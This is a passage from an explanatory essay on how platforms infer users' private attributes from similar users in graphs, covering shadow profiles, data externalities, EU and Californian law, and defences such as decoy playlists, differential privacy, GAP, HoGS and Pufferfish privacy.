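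People have more control over friendships than over similarity edges. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* proves that finding the best way to hide a connection is computationally intractable, but its simple rules of thumb worked well in tests. Cutting a few carefully chosen ties hid a connection better than adding new ones did. This method doesn't work for similarity edges, because a user can't unfriend a stranger who likes the same song.

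Making her playlists private protects U1 against a broker who sees only public data and has no earlier copy, although the platform still has the playlists. The broker then sees no links for her and can do no better than guess her country from how common each country is.

Whether the method can infer U1's country also depends on what U2 and U3 disclose. If U3 also hides his country, U1's score falls to 0.33, and the method still guesses Brazil. If U2 hides hers too, U1's score is 0 after one round. After two rounds it is −0.08, because the only disclosed country within reach is U5's, and the method wrongly guesses Norway. Hiding the attribute protects none of the three Brazilians unless all three hide it.

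### What remains after deletion

Deleting U1's account removes her row from the user-item table, along with her links, but U2 and U3 keep their songs. If U1 later opens a new account and adds p and a, the links form again and her score immediately returns to 0.67. Any other company with an old copy of her playlist and access to U2's and U3's can make the same prediction even if she never comes back. *Privacy Shadow* (2020) studies how predictable a person in a network remains over time.

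The model's weights may also keep a trace of her songs. Removing such traces is called machine unlearning. The goal is the model that the company would have had if it had trained on everything except the deleted data. Retraining from scratch achieves this exactly but requires a full training run.

Removing one person's data is harder in a graph than in an ordinary table, where deleting one row leaves the others unchanged. After two rounds of plain averaging, U1's features have reached U2, U3 and U5, so removing her changes the representations of three of the four remaining users.

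Some methods can delete a user's data with less computation than full retraining. GraphEraser, which Min Chen and co-workers published in 2022, splits the graph into pieces and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Splitting cuts links, so the method tries to keep close communities together to limit the loss of accuracy. In the same year, Eli Chien, Chao Pan and Olgica Milenkovic published a method for simple graph convolution, the design that the Spotify study used. It adds random noise during training and handles a deletion by applying one calculated correction to the weights. The result is provably close, in a statistical sense, to that of full retraining. The method can delete a person's features, a link or a whole node.

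Even perfect unlearning does little against attribute inference, because a pattern learned from thousands of listeners barely changes when one of them is removed. Guessing a user's country by averaging the neighbours' known countries involves no learned weights, so there is nothing to unlearn. Unlearning is useful against a different threat, an outsider trying to find out whether U1's record was in the training data.

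Stored inferences are technically easy to delete but also easy for a company to overlook. If a platform once recorded "probably Brazil" in an advertising table, retraining the model doesn't remove that entry or any copy a buyer holds. The guess may also have become training data, as in Liu and colleagues' Twitter study.

### People who never joined

Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia used the term "interdependent privacy" in 2013 for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what others decide. Their example was Facebook apps that could collect data about their users' friends. An extreme version is the shadow profile, a profile of someone who has no account. Garcia, Goel and colleagues note in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* that networks can gather contact lists through phone apps, and that these lists include people who never signed up.

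Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) showed in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* that members' contact lists can reveal relationships between non-members. A trained model could use the ties between members, along with members' email contacts outside the network, to predict whether two non-members known to the same member were also in touch with each other. This worked even if fairly few people had joined or shared their contacts.

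*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) examined whether a social network could infer the personal attributes of non-users. It varied the fraction of users who shared their contact lists and used only those lists to describe each non-user. The model that predicted non-users' sexual orientation did not receive their age, gender or relationship status, since a network would not have this information about people who had not joined.

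Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested the idea on data from Friendster, a social network that has since closed. He looked at earlier stages of the network's growth and treated people who had not yet joined as outsiders. He then predicted their sexual orientation and relationship status, and checked the predictions against their later profiles. Both attributes follow regular patterns in who is connected to whom. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more users disclosed their contacts, and the two effects multiplied.

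A person who has not joined a social network becomes easier to profile as more of her acquaintances join and share their contacts. Suppose she has 100 acquaintances. If 10% of them are members and 10% of those members share their contacts, the network can link her to one person. Tripling membership alone would raise that to three people, and raising sharing to 50% alone would raise it to five, but doing both would raise it to 15. Suppose also that the attribute has two equally common values and that each acquaintance independently has the same value as her with probability 0.6. A guess based on one acquaintance is then right 60% of the time, and a guess based on the majority of 15 is right 79% of the time.

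Garcia's result shows that a social network could build such profiles, but he does not take it as evidence that platforms actually do, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. He used only basic public information.

Shadow profiles also depend on contact data. U2's phone may contain U1's email address, but U2's playlist contains nothing that identifies U1. A user-similarity graph cannot include someone who has no record, so staying off a music service protects people from similarity-based inference better than staying off a social network protects them from shadow profiling.

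### What a record is worth after similar people have sold theirs

If other people's records already reveal most of what a platform could learn about a person, she has little reason to withhold her own. Economists call the effect of one person's data on others a data externality. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2022) argue that this externality leads platforms to collect more data than is good for society and to pay too little for it.

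To see how, suppose ten people are so alike that one unknown number, such as their income, describes them all. A platform's uncertainty about it, measured as a variance, starts at 1. Each person's record is a noisy reading of the number, with an error variance of 1. After n people have sold their records, the remaining uncertainty is

1 / (1 + n)

and the next sale reduces it by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Suppose also that each person would pay $12 to prevent a full unit of that reduction. The lowest price she should accept then depends on how many others have already sold:

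| Others who have sold | Uncertainty about her | Reduction if she sells too | Lowest price she should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | $6.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | $2.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.083 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.050 | $0.60 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.009 | $0.11 |

If all ten expect the others to sell, each accepts 11 cents. The platform pays $1.09 in total and reduces its uncertainty about each person by 0.91, so each person loses $10.91 and the group loses $109. A single holdout would reduce their own loss by 11 cents and still lose $10.80. The trade goes ahead even if the platform values the data at far less than the harm. If it valued each unit of uncertainty removed at $3, it would gain about $27 for its $1.09.

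The example is exaggerated, because nobody is that similar to nine others. If half the initial variance in her number were unrelated to anyone else's, other people's sales could never reduce the uncertainty about her below 0.5, and her own record would keep some of its value.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, in *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), find that the same effect can hurt or help consumers, depending on whether they share tastes or errors in their data. If their tastes are perfectly correlated and the errors are independent, then in a large population the records of everyone but one person reveal nearly as much as the full set. If the errors are also small, a data broker can profit from a trade that leaves consumers worse off. If tastes are independent but the errors are shared, pooling data helps filter out the common error. Consumers can gain from that, but no broker can profit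 from it.

Higher prices can also harm people who never dealt with the company that collected the data. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models a retailer that shares a customer's data with an insurer, which then changes its beliefs about similar customers. In its example, a policy is worth either 1 or 3 to a customer. The insurer charges 3 if it puts the chance that the customer values the policy at 3 above one third, and 1 otherwise. If one customer's record moves the insurer's estimate for another person from 0.32 to 0.35, that person's price triples. The same data can also lower the estimate for other people below one third, which reduces their price.

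In Sun's model, a right of consent works better than either a free market or limits on data collection. The consent is unusual in that each customer decides whether the insurer may use somebody else's record to set her price. The effect disappears when insurers compete strongly, because prices no longer depend on what an insurer believes a customer is willing to pay.

### The smoker who was never studied

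Not everybody accepts that such inferences invade anyone's privacy. In their 2014 textbook on differential privacy, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth discuss a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may raise his premium as a result, so the study can harm him. In their view it did not leak his private information, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. (Differential privacy, the formal guarantee that builds on this idea, limits how much any one person's record can change a result.)

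There are good reasons for this position. Medicine and social science exist to learn things about people who weren't studied. If a general finding breached the privacy of everyone it applied to, any smoker could block research on smoking and cancer. The remedy would also be unclear, because the study never had the man's data to delete.

Writers on group privacy, including Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, argue that data analysis is often used to act on groups whose members don't know they belong to them. For example, an insurer might charge more to everyone whose playlists resemble those of people with depression, without identifying anyone in the training data. Rules that protect individual records do not address this.

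Under Rainer Mühlhoff's concept of predictive privacy, predicting sensitive information about a person from data about many others violates her privacy if it is done without her knowledge or against her will and can lead to her being treated differently. Using a model to make predictions about a stranger may therefore be wrong even if training it on volunteers' data was acceptable.

Mühlhoff's reply seems the better one for attribute inference, because the insurer in the smoking example already knows that the man smokes and learns something about smokers in general. A platform instead infers a fact that a listener kept back, such as her country or sexual orientation, from songs she didn't think of as revealing. A closer analogy would be an insurer who deduces from a man's groceries that he smokes.

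Dwork and Roth's test does not settle whether inference from particular neighbours is worse than inference from a general pattern. The test is whether the result would be the same without a given person's record. The conclusion about the smoker would be the same whichever participant was removed. The prediction for U1 changes from Brazil to Norway if U2 and U3 withhold their countries, so it depends on identifiable people. However, the test concerns only the people who contributed data, so it shows that U2 and U3 have something at stake but does not address U1, who contributed no country.

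The more important question for U1 is whether her neighbours' data contain something about her that her own record lacks. A sister's DNA test clearly does, and most people would regard it as partly information about both sisters. Friends' home towns do too, to a lesser degree. A stranger's data usually do not if the only link is two shared songs, since U1's own songs already carry that evidence. The vote of U2 and U3 roughly estimates a general pattern from a very small sample. Inference from specific neighbours is therefore a distinct intrusion when the links are real relationships. When the links are shared songs, the complaint is the one Mühlhoff makes about prediction in general, which is equally serious.

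### Inferred data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data about them. U1 can ask a platform to delete her playlists and any country it has inferred and attached to her name, because that is also information about her. She can't ask it to delete U2's playlists. The right closest to Mühlhoff's idea is in Article 21, which lets a person object to profiling for direct marketing at any time and requires the company to stop. This right covers the use of data to make predictions about her, regardless of whose records the predictions came from.

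Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal such things as ethnic origin, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such things only indirectly.

The case came from Lithuania, where a law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission posted most of the contents online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could work out someone's sexual orientation even though no declaration stated it. The Court held that Article 9 covers information that someone can obtain "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", because the stronger protection would otherwise lose its effect. The case is also an example of interdependence, since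 one person's declaration revealed something about a partner who had filed nothing.

A later ruling extended the principle to an online pharmacy's customer data. The lawyer Lynton Brooks explains that data that can indirectly reveal someone's health count as health data even if the company did not intend to process health data. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads these rulings to mean that the mere possibility of inferring a protected characteristic is enough.

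Applied literally to playlists, that reading would cover almost everything, because a model with enough data can infer something about ethnicity or politics from most people's music. A 2025 article on the German legal site Verfassungsblog makes the general point that Article 9 is difficult to apply when AI can make any data relevant. On a more practical reading, Article 9 applies to a company no later than when it infers such an attribute. Age and country, the standard examples in this field, are not on Article 9's list, so only the GDPR's ordinary rules protect them.

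### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have undone the 2022 ruling. According to PYMNTS, it limited the stronger protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic and explicitly excluded information derived by comparison or deduction. This was the most controversial proposal in the leak, according to a comparison of the two texts on the legal site Mondaq. The Commission deleted it before publication, so inferred sensitive data keep their protection.

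The published proposal narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would count as personal only for an organisation that could itself identify the person by means it is likely to use. Under this definition, a firm that received playlists with the names replaced by codes might have been free to compute similarity links between them, and train a model on them, without being subject to the GDPR. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change, saying it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

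The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data. It also makes AI training easier. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, though people would keep a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

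That right to object has the same weakness as every other individual choice described here. A person who uses it removes their own record from the training data, but a model can still predict their private attributes from the remaining records.

None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, before negotiations between the institutions begin. A joint draft by two of its committees, published in June 2026, largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

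### Inferences in American law

California has the clearest American rule on inferred data. Its Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In March 2022 the state's attorney general said in an opinion that a business must include such inferences when a consumer asks what it knows about her, even if it generated them itself. Lawyers writing on JD Supra later that year gave companies the same advice. They added that sensitive inferences had become a focus of the Federal Trade Commission, which had just sued the data broker Kochava over location data that could show who had visited a clinic or a place of worship.

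The right to delete is narrower, because the Californian statute applies it to personal information that a business collected *from* the consumer. A guess that the business computed from other people's playlists doesn't clearly qualify. A Californian listener can therefore find out that a streaming service has labeled her as probably Brazilian, but may be unable to make it delete the label under that provision.

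## Defences: decoys, altered graphs and differential privacy

Besides hiding records, a platform can add misleading evidence. Cecconello and colleagues tried both on the Spotify data, in a defence they call JamShield.

The first defences tested targeted the features that Spotify computes itself, such as danceability, tempo and valence (how cheerful a song sounds). The platform would either add random noise as large as a feature's normal variation or withhold the feature. Neither change made a meaningful difference to the attack. The defences did not alter genres, release years or follower counts, because anyone can look those up elsewhere. Noise also becomes less effective when a model merges a user's playlists. The average user in the data has 14 public playlists, and merging them shrinks independent errors to about a quarter of their size (1/√14).

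### Decoy playlists

Decoys worked better. When an outside program requests a user's public playlists, the platform returns them together with one or more decoys and doesn't reveal which are which. In the experiment, it prepared a decoy in four steps:

1. It temporarily added another user's playlist to the target's collection and measured how far this pushed the attack model away from the right answer.
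2. It repeated this for the other playlists in the dataset and kept the most misleading one, with a penalty for playlists it had already used often.
3. It copied that playlist into the graph as a new node belonging to the target, along with all its links.
4. It adjusted the copy's features slightly, in the direction that misled the model most.

The table shows the average macro F1 over the ten attributes on which a set or graph model had done best.

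| Decoys per user | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.31 |

Cecconello and colleagues describe the effect of one decoy as a 10% reduction, but the score fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of its value. A blind guess would score about 0.34 on these attributes, so one decoy eliminated the model's average advantage over guessing. The model kept a small advantage on some attributes, such as country, where its score fell from 0.18 to 0.13, compared with 0.10 for guessing.

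The experiment favoured the defence. The platform knew the attack model exactly and chose decoys to fool it, and the published results don't include a model retrained on profiles with decoys. Such a model could learn from the decoys themselves, because the platform uses the user's true attribute to choose each one. If men tend to receive a playlist typical of women, a playlist of that kind that doesn't match the rest of the profile becomes evidence that the user is a man.

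The platform also has to know the attribute it is hiding. If a user never told Spotify her age, Spotify would have to infer her age before it could protect it. The platform picks decoys separately for each attribute, so one that hides gender may not hide country. Cecconello and colleagues call their results conservative because the decoys are real playlists, but the fourth step changes the copies' features, and an attacker could recompute some of those features from the songs.

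A decoy works on a similarity graph by linking a user to people who don't share her private attribute. In the five-listener example, suppose the platform adds song c to U1's public record. She then shares two songs with each of U2 and U3 in Brazil and U4 and U5 in Norway, and her score falls from 0.67 to (0 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0.

The new links affect other users too. U4's only neighbour had been U5. If U4 hid their country, and U1 disclosed hers and had the decoy only to hide her age, U4's score would move from −0.5 to 0, so the decoy would protect U4 as well. But if a listener's neighbours had led to a wrong guess about the listener's country, a decoy could just as easily correct that guess.

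### Training a recommender to hide attributes

Decoys protect data that anyone can see. A recommender also leaks attributes through its outputs, and a company can reduce this leakage by changing how it trains the model.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, protect user embeddings from an outsider who has obtained them and knows the attribute for some users. Their method first trains the recommender as usual. It then computes an intermediate distribution between the groups' embeddings, for example men's and women's, and moves both groups towards it while continuing to train on recommendations. If the two groups' distributions coincide, a single user's embedding contains no information about gender, whatever classifier the outsider uses. To limit the damage to recommendations, the method moves larger groups less and keeps the intermediate distribution spread out, since squeezing all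 users together would also erase information about their tastes.

The table shows results for LightGCN, the graph-based recommender in the tests. Balanced accuracy averages the share of men and the share of women that the attacker classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. NDCG measures how high the recommender ranks an item that the user went on to choose.

| Dataset | Gender attack, ordinary training | Gender attack, RAID | NDCG, ordinary training | NDCG, RAID |
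|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| LFM-2B (music) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Last.fm-360K (music) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

On the largest dataset, with 130,046 users, recommendations were as good as before, but much of the leak remained. Across all datasets, attributes and recommenders, RAID cut the attack's balanced accuracy by 29% and NDCG by 6%. Adding random noise to finished embeddings cut balanced accuracy by 19% and NDCG by 59%. Feng and colleagues also tested a form of cross-user inference in which the attacker finds the users with the embeddings most similar to the target's and assumes the target shares their attribute. On MovieLens, this attack's balanced accuracy for gender fell from 0.70 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

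The company needs to know users' gender to train RAID, and each further attribute needs its own term in the training. The method also leaves the listening records unchanged, so it doesn't stop anyone, including the company, from inferring attributes from the songs.

*Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes GERAI, an earlier defence against outsiders who can see a user's past ratings and current recommendations. The recommender uses graph convolution and takes users' gender, age and occupation as inputs. GERAI randomises these inputs and adds noise to the loss function. In a test on 943 MovieLens users, with five recommendations each, the attacker's F1 fell from 0.851 to 0.760 for gender, from 0.697 to 0.677 for age and from 0.277 to 0.260 for occupation. Held-back films appeared among the top five 33.3% of the time,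 down from 36.5%.

Part of this gain only undoes a risk the graph model had created by using gender as an input. The attacker scored 0.810 against an older recommender that learns only from ratings. The study has no baseline for an attacker who sees the ratings but not the recommendations. Some of the remaining 0.760 must come from the ratings, which GERAI does not hide, and that share could be large.

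### Disguising links

Other defences hide who is linked to whom. *GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to a trained GNN's output probabilities so that the outputs for two linked nodes are no more alike than those for two nodes a few hops apart. The noise is only needed on a subset of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. On three citation graphs and two chemical ones, suitable settings reduced the accuracy of link stealing to about 50%, the same as guessing.

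GRID's noise never changes which class has the highest probability, so the model is as accurate as before. GRID therefore can't hide an attribute that the model itself predicts. If the classes are countries, an outsider still receives the same predicted country for each user as they would without the noise. Yuan and colleagues instead removed selected links from a network before publishing it, which targets attribute inference directly but gave only modest protection.

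### What differential privacy guarantees

These defences target particular attacks. Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds against any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. It applies to a randomised procedure M that takes in a dataset and produces an output. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs. A common relaxation adds a small number δ, often 0.00001, to the right-hand side, which allows the guarantee to fail with about that probability.

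The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the differential privacy guarantee. If an observer gives even odds to two possibilities that differ only in the protected record, seeing the output can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest factor e^ε | Greatest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 92% |
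| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 485 million | almost 100% |

GERAI uses a strict privacy budget (ε) of 0.4 for the noise in training, but its budget of 20 for users' features gives almost no guarantee. It splits the 20 over eight features at 2.5 each and blanks out the rest. The gender result is therefore evidence that the noise hindered one kind of attacker, but the formal guarantee for the features adds little to that evidence.

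To achieve differential privacy, a programmer works out the sensitivity of a calculation, which is the most that one record can change the result. The programmer then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a scale of sensitivity/ε.

In a vote among neighbours, differential privacy protects each neighbour's country well but not the target's. U1's two neighbours both live in Brazil and count +1 each, for a total of 2. One neighbour's record can change the total by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 2. The noisy total still points to Brazil 82% of the time. With 16 neighbours who each match the target with probability 0.75, the vote is right 98% of the time without noise and 96% with it.

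### One link or one person

Mueller, Usynin and colleagues (2022), in *Sok*, distinguish two meanings of "one record" in a graph. Under edge-level privacy, D and D′ differ in one link, and under node-level privacy, they differ in one person and all of that person's links. They found that papers on GNNs often don't state which one they guarantee.

D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *SoK*, explain that most methods for publishing graphs protect privacy at the edge level because node-level privacy needs far more noise for the same ε. Removing one link changes many common statistics by a small fixed amount, but removing one person, who might be linked to everybody, can change them by an amount that grows with the size of the graph.

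Edge-level privacy fits a user-similarity graph badly because a listener's choice of one song can affect several links. In the graph that links listeners with two songs in common, removing song a from U2's record deletes two links, and removing the hit p deletes three. With ε = 0.5 per link, the probability of a given output can therefore differ by a factor of up to e^1.5, or about 4.5, depending on whether U2's record includes the hit. Protecting a single song directly would require applying the guarantee to the user-item graph.

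One person's record also affects many other people's results. U2's country, for example, counts in the totals for U1, U3 and U5. If nobody has more than three links, protecting all of U2's contribution at ε = 0.5 requires noise three times as large on each total, and the guess for U1 is then right only 64% of the time. With each further round of graph convolution, a record affects more people's results.

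The standard way of training a neural network with differential privacy limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds noise. It relies on each person affecting only one example. In a GNN, a person affects the examples of everyone close enough to them in the graph. D'Silva and colleagues note that the deep-learning methods in their survey apply the noisy training only to later layers that do no graph convolution.

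### Adding noise to the aggregation

GAP, a method that Sina Sajadmanesh and co-workers introduced in 2022, puts the noise where the data of different users meet:

1. A neural network learns a representation of each node from its own features, without using any links, and the method scales every representation to length 1.
2. For each node, the method adds up the neighbours' representations and adds random noise to the sum. It repeats this on the noisy sums to cover further hops.
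3. A classifier learns from the stored noisy sums and never uses the links again.

The third step uses only results that already contain noise, so it doesn't further weaken the privacy guarantee for the links. For edge-level privacy, the scaling ensures that one neighbour can change a sum by at most 1. Node-level privacy also requires limiting each person to D links and adding noise when training the first network.

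GAP draws its noise from a normal distribution, which greatly reduces the noise needed for node-level privacy when D is large. One person can change D sums by 1 each, but the Euclidean size of the combined change is only √D. The noise therefore grows with √D, while the total over D neighbours grows with D. For a vote with ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and neighbours who match with probability 0.75, the model predicts correctly for a target with the maximum of D links about 70% of the time if D is 100, and about 95% if D is 1,000. A model on a large platform could therefore give every user node-level privacy and still infer a well-connected person's country from her neighbours.

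### When users add the noise themselves

In the defences above, the platform holds the true data. Under local differential privacy, each user randomises her own data before sending it, so she doesn't have to trust the platform. In Xu, Li and colleagues' *HoGS* (2026), each user has a list with one entry for every other user, 1 if the two are linked and 0 if not. Her device flips each entry with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and randomises her features in a similar way.

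The noise is heavy. One of the test networks has 7,083 users of the music service LastFM, with about seven friends each. At ε = 3 the flipping probability is 4.7%, so the list the platform receives from an average user contains about 335 false friends. Because each friendship appears on two lists, the platform can reduce the noise by keeping only the links that both users report. This leaves an average user with about 16 false friends and six or seven real ones.

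HoGS then uses homophily to separate them. It treats the similarity of two users' noisy features as the starting probability of a link and updates it with the two reports. At ε = 3, two positive reports multiply the odds by e^6, or about 400, while one positive and one negative report leave them unchanged. Finally, it replaces each user's noisy features with a weighted average over her probable neighbours.

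The task on the LastFM network was to predict users' home countries from their friends and favourite artists, with half the users' countries as training labels. This is attribute inference, but here success is taken as a sign that the protected data are still useful. The table shows the share of correct predictions when HoGS protected the friendships and left the artists public. GraphSAGE is a GNN that treats a node's own representation separately from its neighbours'.

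| Model | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.0% | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.6% |

A rival method, Blink, scored about 71% or 72% at ε = 3 with every type of GNN tested. This would be expected if the noise had made the friendships useless and the models relied on each user's own artists. If so, protected friendships raised scores by up to 16 percentage points at ε = 5.

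HoGS guarantees privacy for a single link or feature, not for a whole friend list, and it doesn't protect labels. Users could randomise their labels too. Suppose the label is one of two countries and each neighbour reports the true one with probability 0.62, which satisfies ε = 0.5. A neighbour who shares the target's country with probability 0.75 then reports that country only 56% of the time. But a majority vote among 16 neighbours is correct about 69% of the time, and among 200 about 96%.

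### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy compares the results with and without a person's record. It doesn't limit what everyone else's records reveal about her, as Dwork and Roth's smoking example shows. Applying it to an attribute she hasn't disclosed gives that attribute no protection. For example, a plain vote among U1's neighbours, with no added noise, predicts that her country is Brazil. This vote already satisfies the definition with ε = 0 for her country, because her country isn't in the data and so can't affect the result.

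The same gap helps explain why a strict privacy setting only slightly weakened Song and Palanisamy's attack on a social network. The setting limited what any one link could reveal, but the attack relied on patterns across thousands of users.

Even a person whose record is in the data gets less protection than ε suggests if her record is correlated with other people's. Suppose an observer knows that ten relatives all live in the same country, either Brazil or Norway, and asks how many of them live in Brazil. The true answer is 0 or 10. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2, which would hide each person's country well if the ten countries were independent. But the observer can infer the country of all ten with 96% accuracy by checking whether the noisy answer is above 5. If one relative withdraws her record, the observer can still infer her country from the other nine with 95% accuracy.

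Differential privacy also covers groups, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows. A procedure that is ε-differentially private for one record is kε-differentially private for any k records together. For the ten relatives, that gives ε = 5 and a factor of about 148, which is almost no protection. Restoring a factor of 1.65 for the whole group requires ε = 0.05 for each record and noise ten times as large, and the observer is then right 61% of the time.

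This remedy, known as group privacy, also requires a limit on the size of the group. D'Silva and colleagues mention a graph-publishing method, DER, whose designers considered correlations among up to 25 records. A listener with 1,000 similar users belongs to a much larger group.

### Guarantees for dependent records

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised the problem of dependent records in 2011. They proved that no method can guarantee both privacy and useful results without some assumption about how the data came about. In one of their examples, a first friendship between two separate communities in a social network tends to lead to more, so deleting its record doesn't remove its traces. D'Silva and colleagues describe the problem as still unresolved for graphs.

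In 2016 Changchang Liu, Supriyo Chakraborty and Prateek Mittal showed that an observer who knows how people in a dataset are related can learn more from differentially private answers than ε implies. They proposed estimating how strongly each record depends on each of the others and scaling the noise accordingly. If each of nine relatives' records depended on the target's with a strength of 0.3, the noise would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, instead of the ten times needed if the records were treated as fully dependent. Underestimating these strengths weakens the guarantee without any visible sign.

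Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish privacy, which makes the assumptions explicit. Its user specifies pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, such as "U1 lives in Brazil" and "U1 lives in Norway", and a set of plausible descriptions θ of how the data arose. For each pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, each θ and each output y, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(X) = y | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) = y | s₂, θ]

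Here X is the dataset. The description θ can include homophily, so unlike ordinary differential privacy, this condition limits what neighbours' records reveal about the target.

Satisfying the condition takes much more noise where homophily is strong. In the earlier example, 16 neighbours vote and each matches the target with probability 0.75. If the target lived in the other country, the distribution of the total would shift by as much as 18 votes. One way to satisfy the condition, the Wasserstein mechanism, scales the noise to that shift, which raises the noise from 2 to 36 at ε = 0.5. The vote is then right about 60% of the time instead of 96%. Because the total can't exceed 16, this much noise also makes it useless for any other purpose. According to D'Silva and colleagues, Pufferfish has been applied to graphs only once, for simple statistics about communication networks.

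Arpita Ghosh and Robert Kleinberg studied when ordinary differential privacy also provides inferential privacy, which limits how much a result can change an observer's beliefs about a person, regardless of whose data caused the change. It does so when records are independent. They proved that a weaker limit still holds if the observer knows of only weak correlations between records, and that this limit loosens as the correlations strengthen. No useful method can guarantee inferential privacy against an observer with unlimited background knowledge. The limits are loosest for users with many neighbours who strongly resemble them, who are also the users most at risk from cross-user inference.

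### Who has to act

| Defence | Who must act | What it protects, and from whom | Effect on inference from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy playlists | Platform | Attributes, from anyone reading public playlists | Strong against a known attack model, untested against a retrained one |
| RAID | Platform | Attributes, from outsiders with user embeddings | None if the party has the songs |
| GERAI | Platform | Attributes, from outsiders who see ratings and recommendations | None if the party has the graph |
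| GRID | Platform | Links, from outsiders who query the model | None on the attributes it predicts |
| Noise on the aggregation (GAP) | Platform | Each person's links or record, from outsiders | Weak for targets with many neighbours |
| HoGS | Every user | Single links and features, from the platform | Weak for targets with many neighbours |
| Pufferfish privacy | Platform, with a correct model of the dependence | Chosen secrets, from outsiders | Strong, at a heavy cost in usefulness |

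The target can do little by herself. She could add decoy songs to her playlists, but she couldn't tell which ones would help, just as she couldn't tell which songs to remove. Randomising her own data doesn't help much unless her friends do the same. If U1 alone sends a noisy friend list, U2's accurate list still shows that they are friends.

Neighbours could do more, but only if most of them act, and they have little reason to. For example, U2 gains nothing from hiding her country to protect a stranger who likes the same two songs.

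The platform therefore controls most of these defences, and they work against outsiders. It still has the playlists, the true links and often the attribute itself, so none of these measures prevents it from making the inference for its own use. Local noise reduces the information the platform receives, but with enough users the platform can average most of the noise away.
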